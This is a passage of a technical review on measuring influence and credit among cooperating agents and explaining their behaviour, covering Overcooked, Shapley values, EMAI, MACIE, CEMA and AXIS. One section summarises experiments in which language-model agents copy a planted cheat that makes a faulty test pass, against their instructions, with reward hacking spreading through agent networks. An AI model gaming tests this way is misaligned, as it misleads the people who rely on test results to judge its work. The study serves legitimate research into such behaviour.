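They also built kitchens where conventions matter. In one kitchen, only one of the cooks can see which recipe the team has to make. Agents trained together learned signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, and scored 154. When re-paired with new partners, they averaged −55, partly because they kept serving the wrong dish. Training from varied states raised that average only to −17.

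An investigator who finds that B fails with a new partner can check for the same problem by taking situations from their games together and having B play on from each one with its old partner. If B still fails, the new partner's conventions can't be the whole explanation.

Training with many partners helps, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond to a new one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook whose training partners all made onion soup. When a human player began collecting tomatoes, the cook still added onions, producing worthless mixed soups. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise find that adding more varied training partners often isn't enough for an agent to play reliably with new ones.

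Varying the environment can help even if the partner stays the same. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes an earlier finding that an agent trained only with itself, but across many generated environments, got better at working with unseen partners. This fits Gessler and colleagues' explanation. Agents trained with fixed teammates also don't always depend on them. In the setting studied in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), such agents did about as well with new teammates as agents whose teammates changed during training.

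Good results with a new partner may not involve much cooperation either. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired leading *Overcooked* agents with people and with models of people, and measured how much each player relied on the other's actions. In teams that earned high rewards, the players often relied little on each other. They may have just worked in parallel, which would put such agents in the lower left cell of the table.

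### Finding agents whose actions hardly matter

In a large team, an investigator may want to know which agents to examine first. Replacing each one with a random agent for a whole episode is a crude way to find out, because an agent may matter only at certain moments. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMAI, which learns when each agent's actions can be random with little harm to the team's performance.

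EMAI gives every agent a "masking agent". At each step, the masking agent either leaves the original agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. The original policies stay frozen while the masking agents learn. Let J be the team's usual expected reward and J_m its expected reward with masking. The masking agents learn to keep

|J − J_m|

small, and they receive a bonus for each action they randomise. They therefore tend to randomise the actions that matter least. An agent that they rarely mask in a given situation counts as important there.

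To test the method, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of whichever agent EMAI ranked as most important at each step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising an agent chosen by chance:

|R_top − R_usual| / |R_chance − R_usual|.

A value above 1 means the method picks agents whose actions matter more than average. Across seven tasks in battle, football and navigation games, EMAI scored 11% to 118% higher than three other methods. This test closely resembles what EMAI learns during training, so its higher scores are perhaps unsurprising.

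In a football task, adding noise to the observations of the agent that EMAI ranked highest reduced the team's reward by 4.45, compared with 3.45 for the next best method. Replacing some of that agent's actions with ones from successful episodes raised the reward by 1.44, while no other method raised it by more than 0.07. In a survey of 36 people, 75% said that EMAI's choices matched their intuition better than the alternatives.

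These results show how much an agent matters to the team's reward, which differs from how much it influences a teammate's policy. Suppose A always presses a button that earns the team 10 points, while B works in another room and ignores A. If a random A would press it only one time in five, randomising A loses the team 8 points on average, so A is important to the reward but has no influence on B. Now suppose A points left or right, B always goes that way, and both directions lead to the same reward. Randomising A doesn't change the reward, even though A determines where B goes.

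In Chen and colleagues' football example, EMAI highlights the player carrying the ball, then the one receiving a pass, then the one who shoots. Each is plausibly important to the goal, but the ranking doesn't show whether any teammate moved because of that player. An investigator could find out by randomising the highlighted player's actions and recording the teammates' action probabilities.

### Planting a cheat among language-model agents

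Agents built on language models often see each other only through text in a shared file, which makes a peer's behaviour easy to replace. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that use this to study whether agents copy cheating. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiments tested frozen policies, with the conversation serving as memory.

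Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In many conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled as accepted or rejected.

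In the randomised comparisons, Vaid planted the record or chat messages and changed one feature at a time, using the same problems in each condition. An agent's own tendencies therefore could not determine what it saw. These are some of the results for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What changed | Share that cheated before the change | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted cheat in the record → one | 44% | 96% |
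| The cheat appears as the agent's own earlier attempt → as a teammate's | 86% | 100% |
| The cheat is accepted → an audit later reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| No chat message → a warning from an honest teammate | 64% | 21% |

The record clearly affected agents' behavior. But agents copied the cheat in 86% of cases even when it appeared as their own work, so seeing code that passes the test may explain much of the effect. Crediting the cheat to a teammate raised the rate by 14 percentage points. The lower rate after an audit suggests that agents also treated acceptance as a kind of permission.

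Responses varied widely between models. One accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The effect also carried over to a second problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore seems to have depended on the conversation.

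Some of the paper's most striking figures come from weaker comparisons. Vaid reports that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from live teams, whose members produced the records themselves. Problems that invite cheating would lead to more cheats in those records and would also tempt the next agent. In the randomised comparison, the cheating rate without a cheat in view was 44%, so the live-team figures probably overstate the effect.

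The same caution applies to the networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Vaid planted one cheater in each network but did not assign cheating neighbours to the rest. Cheating also became more common in later rounds, when more agents had a cheating neighbour, so the round could explain part of the difference. If the 2% includes networks working on a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated, the choice of problem could also explain part of it.

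Vaid chose which networks had honest agents that posted warnings. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in those networks, compared with 30% where the honest agents stayed silent. The comparison is experimental, but agents within a network affect each other, so the 12 networks provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separate agents would. An investigator could measure how far one cheater's influence spreads by running matching networks with an honest agent in the cheater's place and comparing total cheating.

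## Dividing an effect among several agents

Most of the tests so far change one agent and watch another. When several agents affect each other over many steps, an effect can travel by several routes, so the effects of single changes may not add up to the effect of making all the changes together.

Suppose a trained driving agent has a neighbour on each side. It brakes with probability 0.1 if neither neighbour moves towards its lane, 0.5 if only one does and 0.6 if both do. At one recorded moment both did, so together they raised the probability by 0.5. If an investigator undoes one neighbour's move at a time, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so each neighbour is credited with 0.1, and the credits add up to only 0.2. If the investigator instead starts with neither neighbour moving and adds one move at a time, each is credited with 0.4, and the credits add up to 0.8, which is more than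 the total effect. The credits don't add up to 0.5 because either move alone produces most of the effect, so how much one move adds depends on whether the other neighbour has already moved.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, solves this by averaging each neighbour's contribution over all the orders in which we can add them. In either order, the first neighbour we add raises the probability by 0.4 and the second raises it by 0.1. Each neighbour comes first in half of the orders, so each gets (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, and the two credits sum to the full 0.5.

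For n agents, agent i's credit is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other agents, and |S| is the group's size. The outcome v(S) is what happens when the agents in S act as they really did and the rest take their reference actions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i.

Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a 1985 proof that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The credits sum to the whole effect. An agent that never makes a difference gets no credit. Two agents that always make the same difference get equal credit. An agent's credit depends only on the differences it makes, and never falls when those differences grow.

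The credits can still hide how the agents' effects combine. Suppose another driving agent brakes with probability 0.6 if both neighbours move and 0.1 otherwise. Each neighbour again gets a credit of 0.25, although neither has any effect alone. With only two neighbours, reporting the braking probability for each of the four cases is more informative.

An exact calculation needs the outcome for every group, and there are 1,024 groups for 10 agents and over a million for 20. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which uses credit to train teams of agents, calls the full calculation intractable and instead removes one agent at a time from a finished run. In the braking example, this shortcut would again give the credits of 0.1. It may still work well enough for training, but an explanation based on it could leave most of an effect unassigned.

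### Replaying one agent's reactions

Shapley credits depend on what we choose as the outcome v(S). In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues measure how much of an action's effect passes through the reactions of chosen agents. In the sepsis example, the AI suggested treatment C, and we want to know how suggesting E would have changed the outcome through the clinician. This takes three versions of the episode:

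1. Change the suggestion to E, let everyone respond, and note what the clinician does from then on.
2. Keep the suggestion at C and note what the AI does from then on. For a recorded episode, this is simply the record.
3. Keep the suggestion at C and repeat the AI's later actions from the record, but make the clinician act as in the first version.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome of the third version minus the outcome of the second.

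A simpler approach would show suggestion E only to the clinician and keep the patient's condition and the AI's later actions as they were. But a clinician who responds only to the patient's condition would then always score zero, because nothing this clinician looks at has changed. Letting treatment E reach the patient fixes this, but then a clinician who never overrides the AI can get credit for the treatment's own effect.

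The sepsis simulation varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. At full trust, the clinician accepted every suggestion and so could not pass on any effect, which meant the clinician-specific effect should be zero. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust, while the simpler measure stayed positive. The clinician's reactions still mattered a great deal at a trust level of 0.6, where nearly 40% of the AI actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8 had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75.

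Agent-specific effects don't necessarily sum to the effect through all the agents together. In a later set of 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the effect through both agents by up to 95%. The researchers therefore compute Shapley values, using the effect through each group of agents S as v(S).

### Separating the agents from the environment

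In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition*, Triantafyllou and colleagues also separate the part of an effect that passes through agents' later actions from the part that passes through the environment. Their gridworld experiment with delivery agents shows why the two parts are hard to separate. After the forced switch from a pink object to a green one, the language model that acts as planner sent the agent to the green delivery point. Coloured cells on the way impose random penalties, which are much smaller if the agent carries an object of the same colour. Each route crosses four coloured cells. The average penalties, leaving out delivery rewards, come to these totals:

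| | Pink route | Green route |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrying pink** | −60 | −160 |
| **Carrying green** | −200 | −40 |

The forced choice moves the agent from the top left cell of the table to the bottom right, a total effect of +20. Changing only the route has an effect of −100, and changing only the object has an effect of −140. These sum to −240 rather than +20 because each change does harm when made without the other.

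To get parts that add up, the researchers measure the environment's part after the agents' actions have already changed:

total effect = effect through agents − reverse state effect.

The reverse state effect is how much the outcome would change if the agents kept their new actions but the environment behaved as if the original action had been taken. Here it is −160 − (−40) = −120, so the total effect is −100 − (−120) = +20.

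This formula always balances, but its terms depend on the order in which we make the changes. If we change the object first (−140) and then the route (+160), the effect through the agents is +160 instead of −100. The method averages over orders when it divides credit among agents, but not when it separates the agents from the environment. In the sepsis case, a different treatment at step 10 would have raised the chance of success by 0.82. The method attributes 0.374 of this to later actions and 0.446 to the patient's condition, but the opposite order could give different figures.

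The agents among whom an effect is divided include the one whose action was changed. In the sepsis case, the researchers suggest that the clinician might bear 73.5% of the blame for not choosing the other treatment. This share covers the treatment's effect on the patient and the clinician's own later actions. The remaining 26.5% passes through the AI's reactions, which the clinician may not have been able to foresee.

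In the gridworld, the method gave the planner no credit for its new instruction because it replays actions directly, so the agent walks the green route whether or not the planner tells it to. To find out whether the instruction mattered, an investigator could force the green pickup, keep the planner's instruction at "go to pink", and see where the agent goes.

The researchers also changed the planner's instruction to "pick up green". The total effect was the same as before, but all of it passed through the agents, since the planner cannot touch anything on the grid.

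The method then divides the environment's part of the effect among time steps, giving each step credit according to how much knowing its random events reduces uncertainty about the effect. In the gridworld, only the four steps on coloured cells received credit, and each received less than the one before. The credit fell because the later penalties vary less, even though carrying the matching colour reduces the penalty by an average of 30 at each green cell. A step with high credit is therefore one whose result was hard to predict, and it may not be the step with the largest effect. If nothing in the game is random, no step gets any credit.

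### Assumptions about chance

These calculations concern single recorded episodes, so they depend on how random draws carry over to the altered version. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's values can be ordered so that a higher random draw never produces a lower value in any situation. In the earlier example of the agent that turned after an onion drop, this assumption gives 0.67, the same as when the program keeps its random number.

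Any game and any set of policies can be written in a form that satisfies the assumption, so the assumption doesn't restrict what the agents do. For the same reason, even data from interventions cannot confirm it.

When a variable has more than two values, the investigator also has to choose their order. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much this matters with six agents that moved up, down or straight ahead through a small network and tried to spread out evenly. They had programmed the random draws, so they knew the correct answers for 854 alternative actions. Wrong orders could cause large errors, although the exact reverse of the right order caused little error. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the assumed probabilities that agents act at random were off by up to 0.05.

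In the sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar conclusions. This supports the overall trends, but the figures for an individual patient could still change. An investigator with the simulator's code can avoid this problem by reusing the actual random draws.

### Credit for making teammates more certain

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls its measure of teammates' certainty the Intended Cooperation Value. Computing it requires access to the policies but not to rewards.

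Because the agents choose at the same time, a single step mixes all their effects. To separate them, the researchers apply the chosen actions one at a time, in a random order. After each action, they run the policies of the agents whose actions are still waiting, as if those agents could look at the half-updated game and choose again. The acting agent's score is

Σ [ H(π_j before) − H(π_j after) ],

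where H is entropy and the sum runs over the waiting agents j. The researchers then average over orders and time steps. The waiting agents' real actions are already fixed, so the score describes how they would have responded.

A move that changes a teammate's probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.278 bits. A move that changes them from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) scores zero, even though it reverses what the teammate is likely to do. The researchers recognise this and add measures that compare whole policies, including one that puts each agent in the other's position and checks whether the two would act alike.

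Half-updated games can also be unlike anything in training. For instance, if one agent moves into a cell that another is leaving, both may briefly occupy the same cell.

The score agreed well with the agents' value functions, which are learned estimates of future reward, in a foraging game where three agents had to surround an apple and load it together. In one example, an agent moved to the cell below an apple. This showed its teammates where to go, so they became more certain, and the estimated value rose for all of them. Averages over 500 episodes followed the same pattern.

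In a game of tag, the score and the value function moved in opposite directions for both prey and predators. When predators approached, the prey became more certain of what to do, presumably because it had to flee, but its expected reward fell. Predators did better when they kept several options available, so moves that raised their expected reward lowered their certainty.

The football experiments used TiZero, a strong trained team. Just before one goal, teammates made the player with the ball more certain, while opponents made it less certain. But over 50 episodes, neither group had a noticeable average effect on that player's certainty or value, although its policy changed often. The experiments always applied the opponents' actions first and the teammates' second, and the credits can depend on this order. In the braking example, the first neighbour gets 0.4 and the second gets 0.1.

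### Why the score isn't mutual information

The paper also states that the certainty an action adds equals the mutual information between that action and the teammate's next choice. This can't be true of single actions, because mutual information is never negative and an action can make a teammate less certain.

Suppose A drops an onion three times in four, and B then always turns to the dishes. The rest of the time A waits, and B turns to the dishes half the time. Someone who doesn't know A's move expects B to turn with probability 0.875, so the entropy of B's move is 0.544 bits. Learning that A dropped the onion reduces this to 0, an information gain of 0.544 bits. Learning that A waited raises it to 1 bit, a gain of −0.456 bits. The mutual information between A's move and B's is the weighted average of these gains, 0.75 × 0.544 − 0.25 × 0.456 = 0.294 bits.

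Neuroscientists have met the same issue when asking how much information a single stimulus or response conveys. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) calls responses with negative values misinformative, and *Thinking about the brain* notes that one observation can increase uncertainty even though observations reduce it on average. According to *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, there are infinitely many ways to score single events so that the scores average to mutual information. The influence score of Jaques and colleagues is one of these, and it is never negative.

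Even when averaged over A's actions, the Intended Cooperation Value does not generally equal mutual information, because the two use different baselines. Mutual information compares B's policy after A's move with B's average policy over all the moves A might make. The Intended Cooperation Value compares it with B's policy in the game as it stood before A moved. Suppose B turns to the dishes with probability 0.9 before A moves and 0.5 after any move by A. B's certainty always falls by 0.531 bits, yet the mutual information is zero because B's policy is the same whichever move A chooses. The paper's results for tag include negative averages, which would be impossible if the score were mutual information.

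### Simulating replacements in a learned model

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) divides a team's result among its agents. It fits a causal model to recorded play, then uses the model to simulate episodes in which some agents act at random. Shapley values computed from these simulations measure how much each agent's usual behaviour adds to the result, compared with random actions. Like the masking method EMAI, MACIE measures an agent's importance to the team rather than its influence on a teammate.

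Weinberg tested the method on 90 episodes from four small games with two or three agents each. The agents followed hand-set greedy rules with different skill levels, so the test didn't cover learned policies. In a grid game with two agents, the more skilled one got a credit of 5.33 and the other 4.87. Weinberg takes this as evidence that the method captures differences in skill.

However, the paper doesn't report the effect of replacing an agent in the actual game with a random one. This comparison would have been easy in games this small, and it matters because the model learns from recorded play. The model accounted for 62–78% of the variation in the data, but a model can predict well and still get effects wrong, as the model of follower 1 did when it left out the light. Greedy agents also rarely act at random, so the recorded play contains few examples of the behaviour the model has to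 simulate. Repeated runs gave nearly the same credits, which rules out large sampling errors but not a bias in the model.

Some of the results are also hard to interpret. In a navigation game, all three agents got negative credits, from −6.6 to −10.5, which means the team would have done better if random actions had replaced theirs. Yet the paper reports "positive emergence" for this game. Its index compares the team's result with the sum of the results when only one agent is active at a time. If the result were −60 whatever the agents did, the index would compare −60 with −180, and the team would seem to do much better than its members even though no agent had any effect. For a traffic game, the paper's table gives all three agents negative credits, but its discussion describes them as positive.

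The experiments show that the calculation is fast, averaging 0.79 seconds per game. They provide less evidence about larger teams. Weinberg sampled 12 to 15 groups of agents to save time, but two agents form only four possible groups and three form eight, so an exact calculation would have needed fewer.

### Access and cost

| | Effect decomposition | Intended Cooperation Values | MACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
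| **What earns credit** | Passing on one action's effect on the outcome | Making other agents more certain | Improving the team's result compared with random actions |
| **Access needed** | Policies, the game's transition probabilities and a recorded episode | Policies and full game states | Recorded play with outcomes |
| **Main assumption** | How random draws carry over | That policies respond normally to half-updated games | That the learned model predicts interventions correctly |
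| **Exact cost for n agents** | About 2ⁿ effects, each estimated from many replays | About n × 2ⁿ calculations per time step | 2ⁿ groups, each simulated several times |
| **Cheaper version** | Sampling, with about n(log n)² effects | One random order per time step | Sampling, with about n log n groups per agent |

The time an analysis takes depends on the length of each calculation as well as the number of calculations. In the gridworld, running the language model took more than 90% of the time needed to replay an episode, so a team made up of such models would be much slower to analyse. All three methods also take more time when episodes are longer.

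Unlike the braking example, none of these methods divides a change in one agent's action probabilities among the agents that caused it. An investigator with access to the driving agent's network can do this directly. For each combination of neighbours, the investigator sets the network's input so that those neighbours make their real moves and the others make their reference moves, then records the probability of braking. The Shapley formula uses these probabilities to divide the direct response among the neighbours.

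Computing an exact answer with 10 neighbours takes 1,024 runs of the network and no simulation of the game, so it is often practical. With 20, sampling orders would be quicker.

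## Turning measured effects into explanations for people

An investigator can work with a table of action probabilities, but a passenger who asks why the car changed lanes expects an answer like "it changed lanes because the other car cut in". The lane change also depended on the left lane being free and on the car going straight on at the next junction. Changing any of these conditions might have kept the car in its lane, so an explainer has to choose which one to mention and describe its effect without claiming more than the tests showed.

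### How people choose a cause

People say that a lit match caused a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Quillien (2020, *When do we think that X caused Y?*) proposed that people look for "portable" causes, which would tend to matter in other circumstances too. Quillien and Lucas (2023, *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*) developed this idea, known as the *counterfactual effect size model*. The model assumes that people imagine many alternatives that are likely and similar to what happened, then pick the event that has the largest effect on the outcome across those alternatives.

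When people imagine an alternative, each background event X takes the value x with probability

q(x) = s δ(x) + (1 − s) P(x),

where P(x) is how likely x is in general, and δ(x) is 1 if x happened and 0 otherwise. The stability parameter s sets how closely the alternatives resemble the real situation. The strength of C as a cause of E is then

(average effect of C on E) × SD(C) / SD(E),

where SD is the standard deviation across the imagined situations.

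Suppose a driving agent changes lanes only if the car beside it cuts in and the left lane is free. Both happened, and undoing either one would have kept the agent in its lane. Changing one event at a time therefore doesn't distinguish them, and the Shapley value would give each half the credit. Now suppose cars cut in 10% of the time, the left lane is free 80% of the time, and s is 0.5. In the imagined situations, the other car cuts in with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the lane is free with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

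| | Chance of a lane change if it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Strength as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The other car cuts in** | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| **The left lane is free** | 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 |

The model therefore picks "because the other car cut in". But on a road where cars cut in 90% of the time and the left lane is free only 20% of the time, the strengths become 0.26 and 0.94, and the model picks "because the left lane was free". The agent's policy is the same on both roads, so the choice of cause depends partly on the traffic. An investigator should say which situations the alternatives came from.

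If C and E have no confounder, this strength equals the correlation between them, which is easier to compute. Otherwise the two can differ widely, as they do for the leader and follower 1 in the earlier light example.

Quillien and Lucas found that the model matched people's average judgements well in several earlier data sets. It fits individuals less well. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, asked 47 students about hormones that affect one another in mice. When the question was which hormone was responsible, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the average answers, but only 0.73 with a typical student's answers. About a fifth of the students seemed to ignore what had happened to the mouse they were asked about. An explanation that suits the average reader may therefore leave out the cause that a particular reader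 would have chosen.

### CEMA: ranking causes across simulated histories

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the effect size model into a program called CEMA. In their main example, a car cuts in front of the agent and slows down to turn right, and the agent moves to the left lane. CEMA explains the lane change in four steps:

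1. Rewind the simulation to a point before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 alternative histories from there, drawing the other vehicles' destinations and paths at random from a model of how they might behave.
3. Record whether the agent changed lanes in each history, what reward it got, and simple facts about every vehicle, such as "decelerates", "turns right" or "slower than the agent".
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from these facts, and rank the facts by their weights.

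CEMA also looks for the purpose of the lane change by comparing average rewards in histories with and without it. Here the largest difference was in the time to reach the destination. A simple rule-based language generator then turns the top results into sentences. When a user asks why the car will change lanes, the answer is that this will decrease the time to its goal. If the user then asks why that is faster, the answer is that vehicle 1 will be slower.

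Drawing the other vehicles' behaviour at random makes these correlations better evidence of causes than correlations from ordinary traffic. However, a car about to turn right also decelerates and becomes slower than the agent, so the regression may divide the weight among these facts in a way that doesn't match what the agent responds to. "Slower than the agent" also depends on the agent's own speed. When CEMA measures it during the lane change, part of the association could arise because the agent's behaviour affects the fact that is supposed to explain it.

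The causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' explanations in four driving scenarios. When Gyevnar and colleagues increased one scenario to 20 vehicles, giving 180 facts to choose from, CEMA still ranked the same causes highest.

In a first survey, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance. When the survey didn't highlight which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

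People who answered the trust questions after reading the explanations trusted self-driving cars 0.11 points more than people who answered beforehand. But everyone read both kinds of explanation, so this difference doesn't show what CEMA's explanations did on their own. People who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also trusted the cars more, perhaps because people who already trust such cars like the explanations better. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped readers predict the car's behaviour more accurately.

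### AXIS: a language model questions the simulator

CEMA needs a probabilistic model of the other vehicles and a list of facts written in advance. In AXIS, a large language model decides which changes to try. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, gave the model four kinds of query:

| Query | What the simulator does |
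|---|---|
| *add* | Puts in a new vehicle with a given starting point and destination |
| *remove* | Takes a vehicle out from the start |
| *whatif* | Makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time |
| *what* | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a chosen time, without changing anything |

When a user asks a question, AXIS converts the recorded positions, speeds and manoeuvres into text and gives them to the language model with the question. The model sends one query, the simulator runs it, and AXIS converts the result into text, including the agent's rewards. The model then writes a provisional explanation and sends another query. After at most ten rounds, or earlier if the model replies that it has enough information, it writes a final explanation from the whole exchange.

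The paper uses the same lane change that CEMA explained, with vehicle 0 as the agent, vehicle 1 as the car that cuts in, and vehicle 2 waiting at the junction. The question is why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. Removing vehicle 1 makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane, so the language model concludes that the lane change was a response to vehicle 1. Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane makes the drive less safe and less efficient. Two *what* queries show that vehicle 1 was moving right and that vehicle 2 was giving way. The final explanation is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down.

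These queries support some parts of the explanation better than others. Removing vehicle 1 shows that its presence mattered, but not that its cutting in did. Testing the effect of the cut-in requires a *whatif* query that keeps vehicle 1 in its original lane. DeepSeek-V3, one of the language models tested, wrote that vehicle 0 didn't change lanes when vehicle 1 stayed in its lane. The model in the example also concluded that vehicle 2 had no influence, but it had only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing. It would have needed to remove vehicle 2 or change its behaviour to find out.

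Forcing vehicle 0 to stay in its lane shows what the lane change achieved. Vehicle 0 is a planner, which simulates futures and chooses actions with high expected reward, so the benefit of an action is a plausible reason for choosing it. A trained network may have learned to change lanes whenever it sees brake lights ahead. The lane change could save just as much time, but "to save time" wouldn't be an accurate explanation because the network would be responding to the brake lights.

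### How the explanations scored

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Every vehicle behaved sensibly in five of the scenarios, an erratic driver appeared in two, and some vehicles were hidden from view in three. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a description the researchers had written. It also used the explanation to choose the agent's destination and next manoeuvre from four options each. For comparison, the same five models wrote explanations without the simulator.

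| Language model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Destination accuracy | Next-manoeuvre accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |
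| No explanation | – | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The paper reports relative gains of at least 7.7% in correctness for every model and at least 23% in destination accuracy for four of the five, although the averages in its table give a 7.2% gain in correctness for DeepSeek-R1. The scenarios came with only 22 questions in all, so GPT-4.1's rise in destination accuracy from 0.59 to 0.73 means the judge chose the right destination for 16 questions instead of 13. Accuracy on the next manoeuvre fell for three of the models.

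The AXIS scores are also likely to be too high because of how the researchers selected them. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, and the researchers reported the one with the judge's highest combined score for correctness and quality. Without AXIS, each model had only one attempt. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the simulator doesn't help.

In the preprint of the same paper, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) report correctness averaged over all rounds. AXIS scored higher in 27 of the 50 combinations of model and scenario and lower in 23. These averages include early rounds, before the model had seen much evidence, so they probably understate what AXIS can do. Comparing only the final explanations with the single attempts would be fairer.

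Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest correctness because it used *remove* and *whatif* less. But it also scored lowest without the simulator, and AXIS improved its score more than any other model's except o4-mini's.

The language models had trouble with the harder scenarios. They mostly ignored the erratic drivers and never tried making a vehicle behave irrationally. When told that some vehicles might be hidden, they either missed the hidden vehicle's role or assumed that every vehicle except the agent was hidden. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

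### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the system reached its decision. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) uses this definition, which comes from research on language processing. People can find an explanation convincing even if it isn't faithful, especially when it is about a familiar activity like driving, where a fluent writer can guess why a sensible driver would change lanes.

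The AXIS evaluation mostly measures how well an explanation agrees with such a sensible account. In the researchers' description, vehicle 0 inferred that vehicle 1 was about to turn right. If vehicle 0 had changed lanes for some other reason, an explanation giving that reason would have scored badly, while one repeating the researchers' description would have scored well. Predicting the destination is a more objective test, but an explanation can help the judge simply by mentioning where the car is going.

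Some agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an investigator can edit this text to test whether they use it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) discusses such agents. If the investigator changes the reasoning to call for a right turn, a faithful agent should turn right even if the camera image suggests keeping to the lane. This test can't work for AXIS or CEMA, which write their explanations after the car acts, so editing the text would not affect the car's actions.

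An investigator could instead test whether an explanation predicts how the agent responds to changes that the explainer never saw. Suppose one explanation is that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 cut in, and another is that it did so because vehicle 1 was slow. Both fit the result of removing vehicle 1, but they predict different responses to two further changes:

| Change held back from the explainer | If cutting in was the cause | If slowness was the cause |
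|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 cuts in but keeps its speed | Vehicle 0 changes lanes | Vehicle 0 stays |
| Vehicle 1 is in front from the start and slows down | Vehicle 0 stays | Vehicle 0 changes lanes |

The investigator would run both changes on the frozen policy, then show readers only the explanation and the altered situation and ask them what vehicle 0 will do. If vehicle 0 changes lanes only when both conditions hold, each explanation will fail one of the tests.

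Readers can often predict a car's behaviour from their own knowledge of driving, so the test also needs a group that sees no explanation. A third group could read a well-written explanation of a different episode, to check that any improvement comes from the content. It would help to include agents with a known, unusual rule, such as one that ignores other cars and changes lanes at a fixed point on the road. An explanation that attributes this agent's lane change to another car cutting in is plausible but wrong.

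Predicting what an agent did in a recorded episode is no substitute for this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, even if they assume an internal model of the world guides the agent.

A faithful explanation can still mislead readers about the world. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports an experiment in which people read counterfactual explanations of an AI system's salary predictions. Afterwards, for most of the factors, they gave higher estimates of how much changing the factor would affect a person's salary. The factors included expensive clothes, which people normally see as a result of a high salary. The explanations described what would change the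 prediction, but readers seem to have taken them as advice about what would change the salary. An explanation of an agent should therefore make clear that it describes what the agent responds to, which may differ from what good drivers respond to.

### Answers built from recorded play

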